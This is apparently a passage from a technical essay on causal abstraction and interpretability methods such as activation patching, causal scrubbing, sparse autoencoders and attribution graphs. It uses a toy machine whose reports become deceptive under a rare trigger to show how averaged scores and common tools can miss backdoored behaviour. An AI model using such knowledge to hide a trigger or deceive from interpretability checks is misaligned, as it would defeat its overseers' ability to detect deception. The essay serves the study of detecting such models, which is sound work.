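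Scientific theories show the same pattern. In his workshop comments, *Batter (Man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), Woodward points out that the classical statistical mechanics of dilute gases explains much of their behaviour but fails for specific heats, which require quantum mechanics. The equations of fluid flow, by contrast, keep their form and need only a few numbers from the lower-level theory, such as the viscosity. Robertson therefore attributes autonomy to facts rather than to whole theories. Evolutionary biology doesn't need quantum mechanics to explain why European robins migrate, but explaining how they navigate does require it.

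Some targets require a variable that isn't wholly inside the system. Yablo describes a contestant who wins a quiz because her beliefs about snack foods are correct. Listing those beliefs would give the wrong grain, since she would also have won if the facts and her beliefs had both been different but still matched. Her win depends on the match between her beliefs and the world, which no partition of her internal states alone can capture if the world can vary independently of them.

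### Merging that loses something

Conditional irrelevance covers lossless merging, where the discarded detail makes no difference to the target. Kinney and Lombrozo argue in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* that people also accept lossy merging, and that proportionality can't justify it. For example, "smoking causes lung cancer" ignores how much someone smokes and of what, although these things affect the risk. If explanations are better when they represent more of what the effect depends on, this claim should always be worse than one that includes those details. The same is true if we measure proportionality as the average information that interventions on the cause carry about the effect.

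Merging two values of a variable can discard very little information. In the cigarette example, the invented risks of death before 50 were 2.6 per cent for one brand and 2.4 per cent for the other. If each brand and not smoking are given equal weight, merging the brands discards about a quarter of one per cent of the information about early death. Proportionality still ranks the merged variable lower, even if people care very little about the difference.

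Kinney's alternative is to ask what the lost information is worth to someone who has to act. Suppose an agent learns the value $c$ of the cause before choosing an action $a$, and that $U(a, e)$ is the utility of that action if the effect turns out to be $e$. The agent can then expect

$$\sum_{c} P(c)\, \max_{a} \sum_{e} P(e \mid \text{do}(c))\, U(a, e)$$

If this is no lower after merging some values of $c$, the agent gains nothing from the finer variable and may as well use the coarse one. For example, a doctor might offer extra check-ups to anyone whose risk of dying before 50 is above 1 per cent. Learning the brand never changes her decision, so she can ignore it, but she would need to know it if the threshold were 2.5 per cent. Kinney's later algorithm with Watson also derives its cells from utilities.

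In a comment on Kinney and Lombrozo's essay, Woodward replies that he had lossless or nearly lossless cases in mind, such as the gas. He finds it plausible that people often trade detail for other goals, but he doubts that any single standard for such trades is correct, and he asks how a theory should proceed if everyone's utilities differ. Kinney and Lombrozo are right about what proportionality allows, and Woodward doesn't really dispute it. A lossy merging needs a further premise about how much loss is acceptable, and that premise doesn't follow from facts about what the effect depends on.

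### Who or what fixes the grain

This stems from a disagreement about whether the right level of detail depends on the system or on the interests of whoever studies it. Robertson gives a good argument that it depends on the system. Biologists mostly ignore quantum physics, and this works well. If they did so only because the equations are too hard to solve, their success would be a stroke of luck. A better explanation is that most of the physical detail makes no difference, given the facts biologists use. Wanting a simple theory also doesn't make one possible. Woodward cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observe that if large-scale behaviour were sensitive to every small detail, modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks. Some summaries, such as temperature, pressure and volume, also serve many questions at once, which would be surprising if each questioner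 simply imposed a preferred level of detail.

One reason to consider people's interests is that someone has to choose the target. Even with a fixed target, most useful summaries lose something, so someone has to judge which losses are tolerable. Kinney and Lombrozo point out that people value the claim that smoking causes lung cancer because they want to avoid cancer. Interests also affect which explanations are available for comparison. Woodward assesses only explanations that someone can actually produce, which excludes a proof that physics implies some fact about the stock market "in principle".

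Franklin-Hall sees two ways to limit the choice of variables and is wary of both. One could require variables to correspond to "natural" properties, but philosophers would probably copy their list of natural properties from current science. Or one could prefer variables that people can manipulate, as John Campbell has proposed, but then the right level of explanation would change whenever someone invented a new instrument.

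The two sides are compatible on most points if we distinguish their claims. The inquirer's interests determine the target and the tolerable error. Whether a particular partition meets that standard is a fact about the system, and the inquirer can be wrong about it. The two sides still disagree about whether anything besides interests can determine how much error to tolerate, and nobody in this debate has produced a standard that doesn't depend on interests.

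### What the machine says and why it says it

If the question is what the four-state machine will output, merging its states by output gives a proportional description. Changing $m$ alone flips the output, so $m$ is unconditionally relevant. But given that the machine is in the cell "says 1", whether its state is (1, 0) or (0, 1) makes no difference to the output. Citing the exact state would therefore add unnecessary detail, like citing scarlet when any red would have the same effect.

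The question of why the machine output 1 has a different target. On the interventionist view, an answer has to identify changes that would have changed the output. In state (0, 1), setting $m$ to 0 would have done so. In state (1, 0), $m$ is already 0, so the same intervention would have had no effect. Merging by output puts both states in one cell, so the cell doesn't determine the answer, and the merging is not proportional to this target. As an explanation, it is also close to Molière's joke, since it amounts to saying that the machine output 1 because it was in a state that makes it output 1.

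If $g = 1$, half of all doors are locked, and the trigger is rare, then the explanation "It said 1 because the door was locked" is correct for nearly all reports of a locked door, and (0, 1) is a deviant micro-state in Robertson's sense. Adding "provided the trigger is absent" makes the explanation exact, but it then covers none of the false reports.

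## Testing a summary by swapping activations

Researchers can test a summary of a network with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the summary predicts. This tests in practice whether the summary commutes with interventions, using only activation values that real inputs produce.

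### A base input and a source input

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = x + y$, stores it at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a base input, say (1, 2, 3), and a source input, say (4, 5, 6).
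2. Run the network on the source and record the activations at $L$.
3. Run the network on the base, but replace the activations at $L$ with the recorded ones and let the computation continue.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level algorithm. $S$ comes from the source and is 9, $z$ comes from the base and is 3, so the algorithm predicts 12.
5. Compare the network's output with the prediction.

The share of pairs on which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy:

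$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of base and source pairs, $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ and $A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$ are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

The pair above can't distinguish the hypothesis from the alternatives of adding $y$ and $z$ first or $x$ and $z$ first, because all three algorithms predict 12. If the source is instead (4, 6, 9), they predict 13, 16 and 15, respectively.

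Swapping activations tests which activations a hypothesis merges, as well as where it locates a variable. The sources (4, 5, 6) and (3, 6, 1) both give $S = 9$, so the hypothesis puts the activations they produce at $L$ into one cell. If this is right, swapping either set into any base must have the same effect. If the effects differ, the cell is too coarse. But the test can't detect a difference that doesn't affect the recorded output. In the four-state machine with $g = 1$, suppose the base is a locked door without the trigger, which gives state (1, 0), and the source is an open door with the trigger, which gives (0, 1). Swapping the whole state leaves the output at 1, so merging these states passes the test even though one is honest and the other is deceptive. Swapping only $m$ gives state (1, 1) and changes the output to 0.

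Even the smaller swap needs a source that contains the trigger, because otherwise $m$ is 0 in every run.

Interchange interventions were meant to improve on probes, small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in the computation. They also used interchange interventions to study two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, was right on 88 per cent of a hard test set and partly matched the intermediate steps of a logical algorithm for the task. An older type of network was right on 46 per cent and showed no such match.

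### Learning where the variable lies

Swapping requires a location, and a high-level variable often doesn't occupy neurons of its own. Distributed alignment search looks for it in a new set of coordinates. An alignment map $\phi$ converts the activations into these coordinates, the experimenter swaps a chosen few of them, and the inverse map converts the result back. If $\phi$ is a rotation and the swap concerns a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, then

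$$h' = h_b + \big(v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b\big)\, v$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source. The swap gives the base run the source's value along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

The search starts from a random $\phi$ and keeps the network's weights fixed. It adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible, then measures the accuracy on new pairs. The search therefore selects the location by its effect on the output, which the test also measures.

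Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the search to GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Up to layer 4 they could locate $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the total. In between, $x + y$ fitted better than the other partial sums, but no partial sum fitted fully. They conclude that the network is in different computational states for different inputs. Average accuracy can't show this, because an algorithm that always fits some inputs and never fits others can have the same score as one that fits every input some of the time. They propose a combined model that applies each algorithm only to the inputs it fits and assumes no intermediate steps for the rest. The combined model becomes less accurate as it applies algorithms to more of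 the inputs.

One hypothesis, that the network adds all three numbers at once and then returns the total, scored perfectly at every layer. This is Jenner's trivial summary again, in which the summary variable already contains the answer. The perfect score shows only that the 256 swapped coordinates are enough to carry the inputs' effect on the output.

### Resampling whatever should be interchangeable

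An interchange intervention leaves everything outside the swapped part as it was in the base run, so it doesn't test whether the rest of the network contains distinctions the summary ignores. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests this. The experimenter first states a hypothesis about which parts of the network compute which features, and which parts don't matter. Then, working back from the output, the experimenter replaces each part's activations with those from another input, chosen at random from the inputs on which that part's feature has the same value. For parts that supposedly don't matter, the replacement can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed network should perform about as well as the original.

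In the addition example with the base (1, 2, 3), the activations at $L$ can be replaced with those from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8), and the output should still be 6. If $L$ actually holds $x$ alone, the output will be 5 and the hypothesis fails. However, the test doesn't reject a hypothesis for making too many distinctions. If no two activations are interchangeable under a hypothesis, it permits no replacements and always passes.

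The usual measure of performance is an average, and errors can cancel in it. Suppose that the four-state machine has $g = 1$, that the trigger is independent of the door, and that we measure how often the report is true. The hypothesis is that $m$ doesn't matter, so we replace it with the $m$ from a random input. If a share $p$ of inputs contains the trigger, the original machine gives a true report with probability $1 - p$. So does the scrubbed machine, because its new $m$ is 0 just as often. The hypothesis passes for every value of $p$, although scrubbing changes a share

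$$2p(1-p)$$

of the individual reports. At $p = \tfrac12$ this is half of them. Scrubbing makes some true reports false and equally many false reports true.

Comparing the two machines on each input would reveal the changes. Interchange intervention accuracy makes this kind of comparison, so errors can't cancel out, but rare errors still have little effect on the score.

### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

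A low score counts against a hypothesis, at least for the locations and maps that the experimenter tried. Whether a high score counts in its favour depends on the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be any invertible function, one can match a network perfectly to any algorithm for the task it solves. They make five assumptions:

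- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output on every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

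The proof uses the map as a lookup table. There are more real numbers than inputs, so we can choose new coordinates that each identify the input on their own. One of these coordinates represents the algorithm's variable. After a swap, it identifies the source input, while the others identify the base input. If the two inputs differ, no ordinary run produces this combination, so we can map it to activations that make the network give the output the algorithm predicts.

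Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 6, 9) again. A map built for the algorithm that first adds $x$ and $y$ turns the mixture into activations that lead to 13. A map built for the algorithm that first adds $y$ and $z$ turns it into activations that lead to 16. Both algorithms score perfectly on the same network, because the map contains the answers. (The full proof also has to keep the map invertible and to preserve the necessary information for later layers.)

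This proves only that such a map exists, and nobody could learn an infinite lookup table. But experiments in the same paper show that trainable maps also give misleading results. One task was to decide whether $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$ are both true or both false. With linear maps, the accuracy of an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fell substantially in the third layer of a small trained network. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even for networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy on this yes-or-no task.

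The other task was indirect object identification, completing the sentence about Mary and John with the correct name. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They tested an algorithm that first determines the order in which the names appear and then chooses a name. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly, although these models can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

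None of the maps got much above 50 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that copies $x_1$ and computes everything else afterwards. On the name task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data.

### The illusion argument

Allowing only linear maps may not avoid the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a swap along a single direction can mislead, because that direction can combine two others that do nothing separately. A *disconnected* direction differs between the two inputs, but nothing later in the network depends on it. A *dormant* direction could change the output, but it has nearly the same value on all ordinary inputs. A swap along their sum transfers part of the difference in the disconnected direction to the dormant one, which can then change the output.

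Their smallest example turns a number $x$ into three activations $(x, 0, x)$ and then outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The first activation is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. A swap along the sum of the first two directions changes the base's activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Swapping the third activation would give the same output, but here the third activation hasn't changed.

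Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to select the other name. An MLP layer, which processes each token position separately, lies between them and seemed to contribute little. Its 3,072 activations affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. A distributed alignment search still found a direction there that seemed to carry the name's position:

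| What the swap replaced | Preference for the correct name removed | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the matrix's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that doesn't | 0% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

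The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two names, so a figure above 100 per cent means the swap reversed the preference on average. Replacing one direction of the MLP layer had a large effect, but replacing the entire layer had almost none. This is expected if the direction is the sum of a disconnected part and a dormant part. Swapping the whole layer changes the disconnected part only within dimensions that don't affect the matrix's output, and the dormant part hardly differs between the inputs.

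### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first object to the test that removes the part of a direction that has no effect and checks whether the swap still works. In the three-activation example, they calculate that the third activation, which everyone agrees carries the signal, keeps only 20 per cent of its effect under this test, so it would count as an illusion too.

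The calculation depends on leaving the remaining part of the vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as swapping along a direction normally requires, returns the output to 5 and preserves the whole effect. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because the example has only one output and both directions reduce to the same vector. So the test doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the coordinates exchanges the two directions. In GPT-2, the matrix has 768 outputs and the test can distinguish between directions.

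Wu and colleagues also argue that it is normal for a direction to overlap with dimensions that don't affect the next matrix's output. Activations vary in many directions across inputs, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid those dimensions. A faithful direction can therefore have a part with no effect.

Wu and colleagues' remaining objections concern the evidence. They regard an accuracy of 4 per cent as a failure to find anything, and say they often see much higher values, such as about 85 per cent in a study of the language model Alpaca. They also point out that a model's preference can be halved without changing its answer, for example when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this point, and replied that several components often share one signal, so three such shifts together would change the answer. In a second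 experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

Makelov and colleagues have the stronger argument about the MLP layer, since the whole-layer swap is good evidence that the model doesn't normally use it to pass on the name's position. Wu and colleagues are right that having an ineffective part doesn't by itself make a direction spurious, and that nobody following their standards would have accepted the result. Their debate left open whether a direction could score well on many new examples and still be spurious.

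### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes features that join a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The network may use both directions for different purposes, so neither has to be disconnected or dormant.

The paper's example comes from English grammar, where the number of the subject determines the verb ("the key is", "the keys are") and gender has no influence on it. Suppose someone claims that a language model uses gender to choose the verb, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". We start with an ordinary model that has a direction controlling the number of the verb, and add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But an alignment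 map can combine the neuron with the number direction into one variable. If we swap the value of that variable from "the woman" into "the man", the model continues with "are".

The algebra shows how a linear map does this. Swapping one coordinate under any invertible linear map gives

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, w$$

where $r$ is the direction along which the swap measures the difference between source and base, and $w$ is the direction along which it changes the base. For a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same. For other linear maps they can differ, as long as $r \cdot w = 1$, so $r$ can follow gender while $w$ includes a large component along the number direction.

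Suppose every sentence has the value −2 on the number direction, and the verb becomes plural when this value exceeds 1. Masculine and feminine values differ by 2 on the gender direction, so a map that multiplies this difference by 1.6 moves the base's number value from −2 to 1.2 and produces a plural verb. A rotation that combines the two directions equally moves it only by 1, to −1, so the verb stays singular.

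Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the variation within each group. The multiplier must be large enough that a source from the other group pushes every base across the threshold, but small enough that a source from the same group never does. Rotations can't amplify a difference, so they need a larger separation, but a second theorem shows that they can find parasite features too.

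### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Both main experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than the usual rotation. The experimenters swapped one of the two coordinates. In the first experiment, they trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make gender control the verb in Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, and tested them on 50 new pairs. The more flexible maps had strong effects, especially at layer 4, and these were larger than the effects of rotations alone.

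They repeated the experiment on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best such map made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT2-medium, the figure was about 12 times for both kinds of map, so plain rotations may have found parasite features in that model.

To interpret the maps, the team moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the output at each. Masculine and feminine subjects were separated along one diagonal, and the verb changed from singular to plural along the other. For ordinary number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

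The gender example wouldn't mislead anyone, because the unmodified model still writes "the woman is". The second experiment concerns a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed in a benchmark for interpretability methods, that language models might have a carry variable when they add numbers. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. If a model has a variable for this carry, swapping in its value from $18 + 11$, which is 0, should change the model's answer to $27 + 64$ from 91 to 81.

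Rotations couldn't find such a variable in Llama3.1-8b, a model with about 8 billion parameters that answers over 99 per cent of these sums correctly. The slightly more flexible map found one, with the best results at layer 20. Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others, which meets the standard that the factual recall experiment failed to meet.

Two checks suggest that the model doesn't use the two coordinates identified by the map. First, deleting them from the residual stream lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random planes left it at about 99.1. If the digits are random, 45 per cent of such sums involve a carry, so the model should have made many more mistakes if it depended on these coordinates. Later layers can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence but not proof. Second,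 other maps were trained to make the carry change the answer by some other number, from 1 to 9. A change of 7, for example, would turn 91 into 84, which makes no sense as arithmetic. Every map succeeded on at least 96.6 per cent of tests.

The second check is more convincing. If a method finds a variable that subtracts 7 about as easily as one that subtracts 10, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries in this way. The model may still have a carry variable in another form, perhaps a non-linear one.

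A swap can show that a network's activations distinguish two groups of inputs and that some change to those activations changes the output as desired. It doesn't show that the network itself uses the distinction to compute that output. A summary that includes an unused distinction can therefore score high on the test without being faithful.

The weak point of the argument is the word "unrelated". Sutter and colleagues have no general definition of when two directions operate independently. They suggest it should usually be enough that the directions concern unrelated features of the data or that they don't interact within the network. The answer is obvious for gender and verb number, but less familiar cases will require judgement.

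### Restricting the map and adding controls

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This rules out lookup tables, and in the Pythia experiments the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's actual performance much more closely. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and some networks appear not to. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps where there is independent reason to accept this assumption. Otherwise one has to trade accuracy against complexity without a principled rule for doing so. Parasite features show that even linear maps can give misleading results.

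The test is stricter if the map is fixed in advance, using either single neurons or a direction derived from a known mechanism. Makelov and colleagues used the direction in the residual stream that most strongly changes which name the later attention heads attend to. Swapping activations along it removed 111.5 per cent of the preference for the correct name and changed 45.1 per cent of predictions. This is better evidence than an equal score for a learned direction, because they didn't fit the direction to the results of swaps. But deriving such a direction requires already knowing much of the mechanism, and using single neurons misses variables spread over many of them.

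Testing on new kinds of input also helps, but not always. It exposed the maps that failed on new names, but not a parasite feature in Llama3.1-8b that let the topic of a review control its sentiment. The experimenters trained the map to treat entertainment as positive and food as negative, regardless of the adjectives. When all the nouns and adjectives were new, swapping the topic still made the intended sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the opposite one.

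Controls that a false hypothesis should fail are more informative. One can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, or to a deliberately absurd algorithm such as carrying a 7, and compare the scores. One can also swap the whole component, delete the variable, or run the unmodified network on the relevant inputs. Suppose that the four-state machine has $g = 0$ and stores $t$ without using it. A map that measures $t$ and changes $m$ makes the report flip whenever the source has the trigger and the base doesn't, as if the machine were deceptive. But without a swap, the machine's reports stay true when the trigger is present.

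## What interpretability tools merge or leave out

Swapping activations tests a summary that somebody has already proposed. Researchers usually get these summaries from tools that turn an activation vector into something readable, such as a plot, a list of words or a paragraph of text. Any such tool merges all the vectors for which it gives the same output, so it is an abstraction map. Most of these tools also come with a score for how much information they lose, usually averaged over ordinary inputs.

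### Projection and clustering

The simplest tools keep the few directions along which activations vary most and drop the rest. Principal component analysis and the closely related singular value decomposition both find such directions. If the columns of the matrix $V_k$ are the $k$ directions kept, the map is

$$\tau(h) = V_k^{\top} h$$

and two vectors share a cell exactly when they differ only in the dropped directions. Clustering sorts the vectors around a small number of centres and keeps only the nearest centre, so each cell is the region around one centre.

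In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks still behave the same way after such simplifications. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. In a correct sequence, such as ([]){}, each closing bracket matches the most recent bracket still open. They tested the transformers on predicting closing brackets that come at least 10 positions after the opening brackets they match.

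To find the bracket that needs closing, a network has to look back through the sequence, which it does by attention. Each position produces a vector called a query, and each position it can look back to has a vector called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more information the current position takes from that key's position. Plots of the activations suggest that the first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and that the second layer uses this depth to find the bracket to close. People had already written a similar algorithm for the task by hand.

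The team simplified the second layer's 32-dimensional keys and queries either by projecting them onto their leading directions or by replacing each one with its nearest cluster centre. Both methods used activations from 1,000 training sequences. The team then counted how often the simplified network made the same prediction as the original.

On sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, a simplified version of the network with four dimensions agreed with the original nearly 100 per cent of the time. On new patterns, the simplified versions often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time. It often succeeded at depths 11 and 12, where a simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly.

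The simplified networks blurred the exact depth of a bracket but kept whether the depth was odd or even. Knowing whether it is odd or even helps because a bracket and its partner always have an even number of positions between them. When the networks made errors, they therefore tended to attend to positions an even number of steps away from the right one. Short, familiar sequences probably contain few wrong brackets to confuse with the right one, so the coarser information is enough.

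The familiar patterns were also an unusually easy test because they were at most 30 brackets long, much shorter than most of the training data. In an appendix, Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh sequences from the training distribution. Nearly all of these had new patterns, and the results were almost the same as on long sequences with new patterns. So the simplified networks could fail on ordinary new data as well as on strange inputs.

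A third simplification, which used no data, gave all the attention to the best-matching position instead of spreading it over several. This merges all attention patterns that peak at the same position. The simplified network was faithful to the original on every test except deep nesting, where it did slightly better. The original sometimes gives most of its attention to the correct bracket but still gets the answer wrong because it also attends to others. Anyone who relied on the simplified network would therefore overestimate the original's reliability.

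Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer transformers trained on Java to predict the next character of code, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference. Human-written code may also contain other clues about which bracket comes next.

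The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. One head, which seems to copy such words, was especially sensitive. Reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in another language. Averaging over all heads and characters would have hidden most of this.

These networks were small, and simplifying a whole circuit at once might have larger effects. The same problem also arises in neuroscience. Friedman and colleagues point out that early retina research used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so researchers could not have discovered their function with those stimuli.

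### How 99.99 per cent of the variance can miss the point

One explanation for these gaps is that the data used to find the directions were too narrow. Another is that a feature can be important without contributing much to the variation between activations. The usual score for a reconstruction $\hat h$ of the activation $h$ is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

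where $\bar h$ is the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

Suppose the four-state machine has $g = 1$ and stores three independent numbers. The first records something irrelevant to the report, such as whether the question came in the morning or the afternoon, and is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The second is 0 if the door is open and 10 if it is locked, again with equal probability. The third is 10 if $m = 1$ and 0 otherwise, and the trigger appears on one input in 10,000. A number that equals $s$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $s^2p(1-p)$, so the three variances are 100, 25 and about 0.01.

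If a summary may keep only two of the three numbers, the choices are:

| Numbers kept | Variance explained | Reports predicted correctly, all inputs | Reports predicted correctly, inputs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| time of day and $x$ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 0% |
| time of day and $m$ | 80.00% | 50% | 50% |
| $x$ and $m$ | 20.01% | 100% | 100% |

Principal component analysis selects the summary in the first row. The summary in the last row has by far the lowest score, but it is the only one that always predicts the report. It also determines whether the report is true, which the first summary does not.

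The activation moves as far when $m$ changes as when $x$ changes. The variance of $m$ is tiny only because $m$ is almost never 1. For that variance to reach one per cent of the total, the trigger would have to move the activation by about 112, more than five times as far as the time of day does. Error on such rare inputs also barely affects average agreement with the machine's output. A separate score for triggered inputs would reveal the problem, but computing one requires having such inputs and knowing that they form a group.

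### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. For each item, or feature, it computes a strength $a_i$, which is usually zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the features' directions $d_i$:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i a_i\, d_i$$

The vector $b$ is the same for all inputs. Training favours accurate reconstructions but penalises having many features active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, then give it a label such as "round brackets".

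Vectors with the same feature strengths fall into one cell, so the summary omits whatever part of $h$ the features fail to reconstruct. A reader who uses only the labels also merges different strengths, along with any differences between the texts that activate the same feature. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* describes testing the labels by having a language model predict each feature's strength from its label, then patching the resulting activations into the network. If the dictionary and its labels captured everything that mattered, the network should behave almost as before. But the autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect even without the labels.

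The dictionary's size affects which distinctions its features capture. A small dictionary might have a single feature for brackets, while a larger one has separate features for round and square brackets. This is called feature splitting. It is a refinement if the new features together cover exactly what the old one did.

Feature absorption is more troublesome. Suppose that one direction means "starts with S" and another means "snake". If each direction has its own feature, two features must be active on the word "snake". But if the direction of the "snake" feature is the sum of the two, that feature alone gives the same reconstruction, and the sparsity penalty favours this solution. The "starts with S" feature then stays at zero on "snake", although it is active on "sun" and "stone". A summary that uses only the "starts with S" feature puts "snake" in the same cell as "dog", and measuring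 the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem.

The features a dictionary learns also depend on its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of a model with dozens of odd habits that had one common cause. A dictionary trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but the auditors found none for the common cause. Someone who saw only the active features would have had to guess what connected them.

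Most sparse autoencoders also cover just one layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that this makes it difficult to follow information through the network. They instead trained a single dictionary on the activations of all layers, so that the same features can describe each layer. This makes the layers easier to compare, but neither a shared dictionary nor separate ones by themselves ensure that the summaries meet the commuting condition.

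### Attribution graphs

For a particular prompt, an attribution graph connects features by using gradients to estimate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. The full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers remove nodes with little influence and combine features with similar roles into one node, often by hand.

Researchers remove a node based on its effect on one prompt, but the same feature may be important on another. Combining nodes can hide different effects, as total cholesterol does, because people tend to group features with similar labels, and these features can affect the output differently. Suppose two features have similar labels and the same strength, but one raises the score of an answer by 0.9 and the other lowers it by 0.8. The combined node has a net effect of 0.1. If the researchers remove every node with an effect smaller than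 0.2, this node disappears from the graph, although switching off either feature would change the score by at least 0.8.

A graph can still be a good summary for a narrow question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491. The graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91, which came from the model's own earlier calculation, and one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the calculator. The feature for 91 had more influence on the answer. It merges 491 with 391 and 591, but this does no harm here because the last two digits are enough to distinguish 491 from 492. The same graph wouldn't explain why the answer was 491 and not 591.

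### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, turns an activation into a short list of single words. These are the words the activation would tend to make the model say, immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The lens takes the Jacobian from the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ to the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$, and averages it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

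$$(J_\ell)_{ij} = \text{average of } \frac{\partial z_i(t')}{\partial h_j(t)}$$

Here $h_j(t)$ is the $j$-th number in the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $z_i(t')$ is the $i$-th number at the final layer and position $t'$.

To read an activation, one skips all the remaining layers, multiplies by $J_\ell$ instead, and then applies the model's usual final step:

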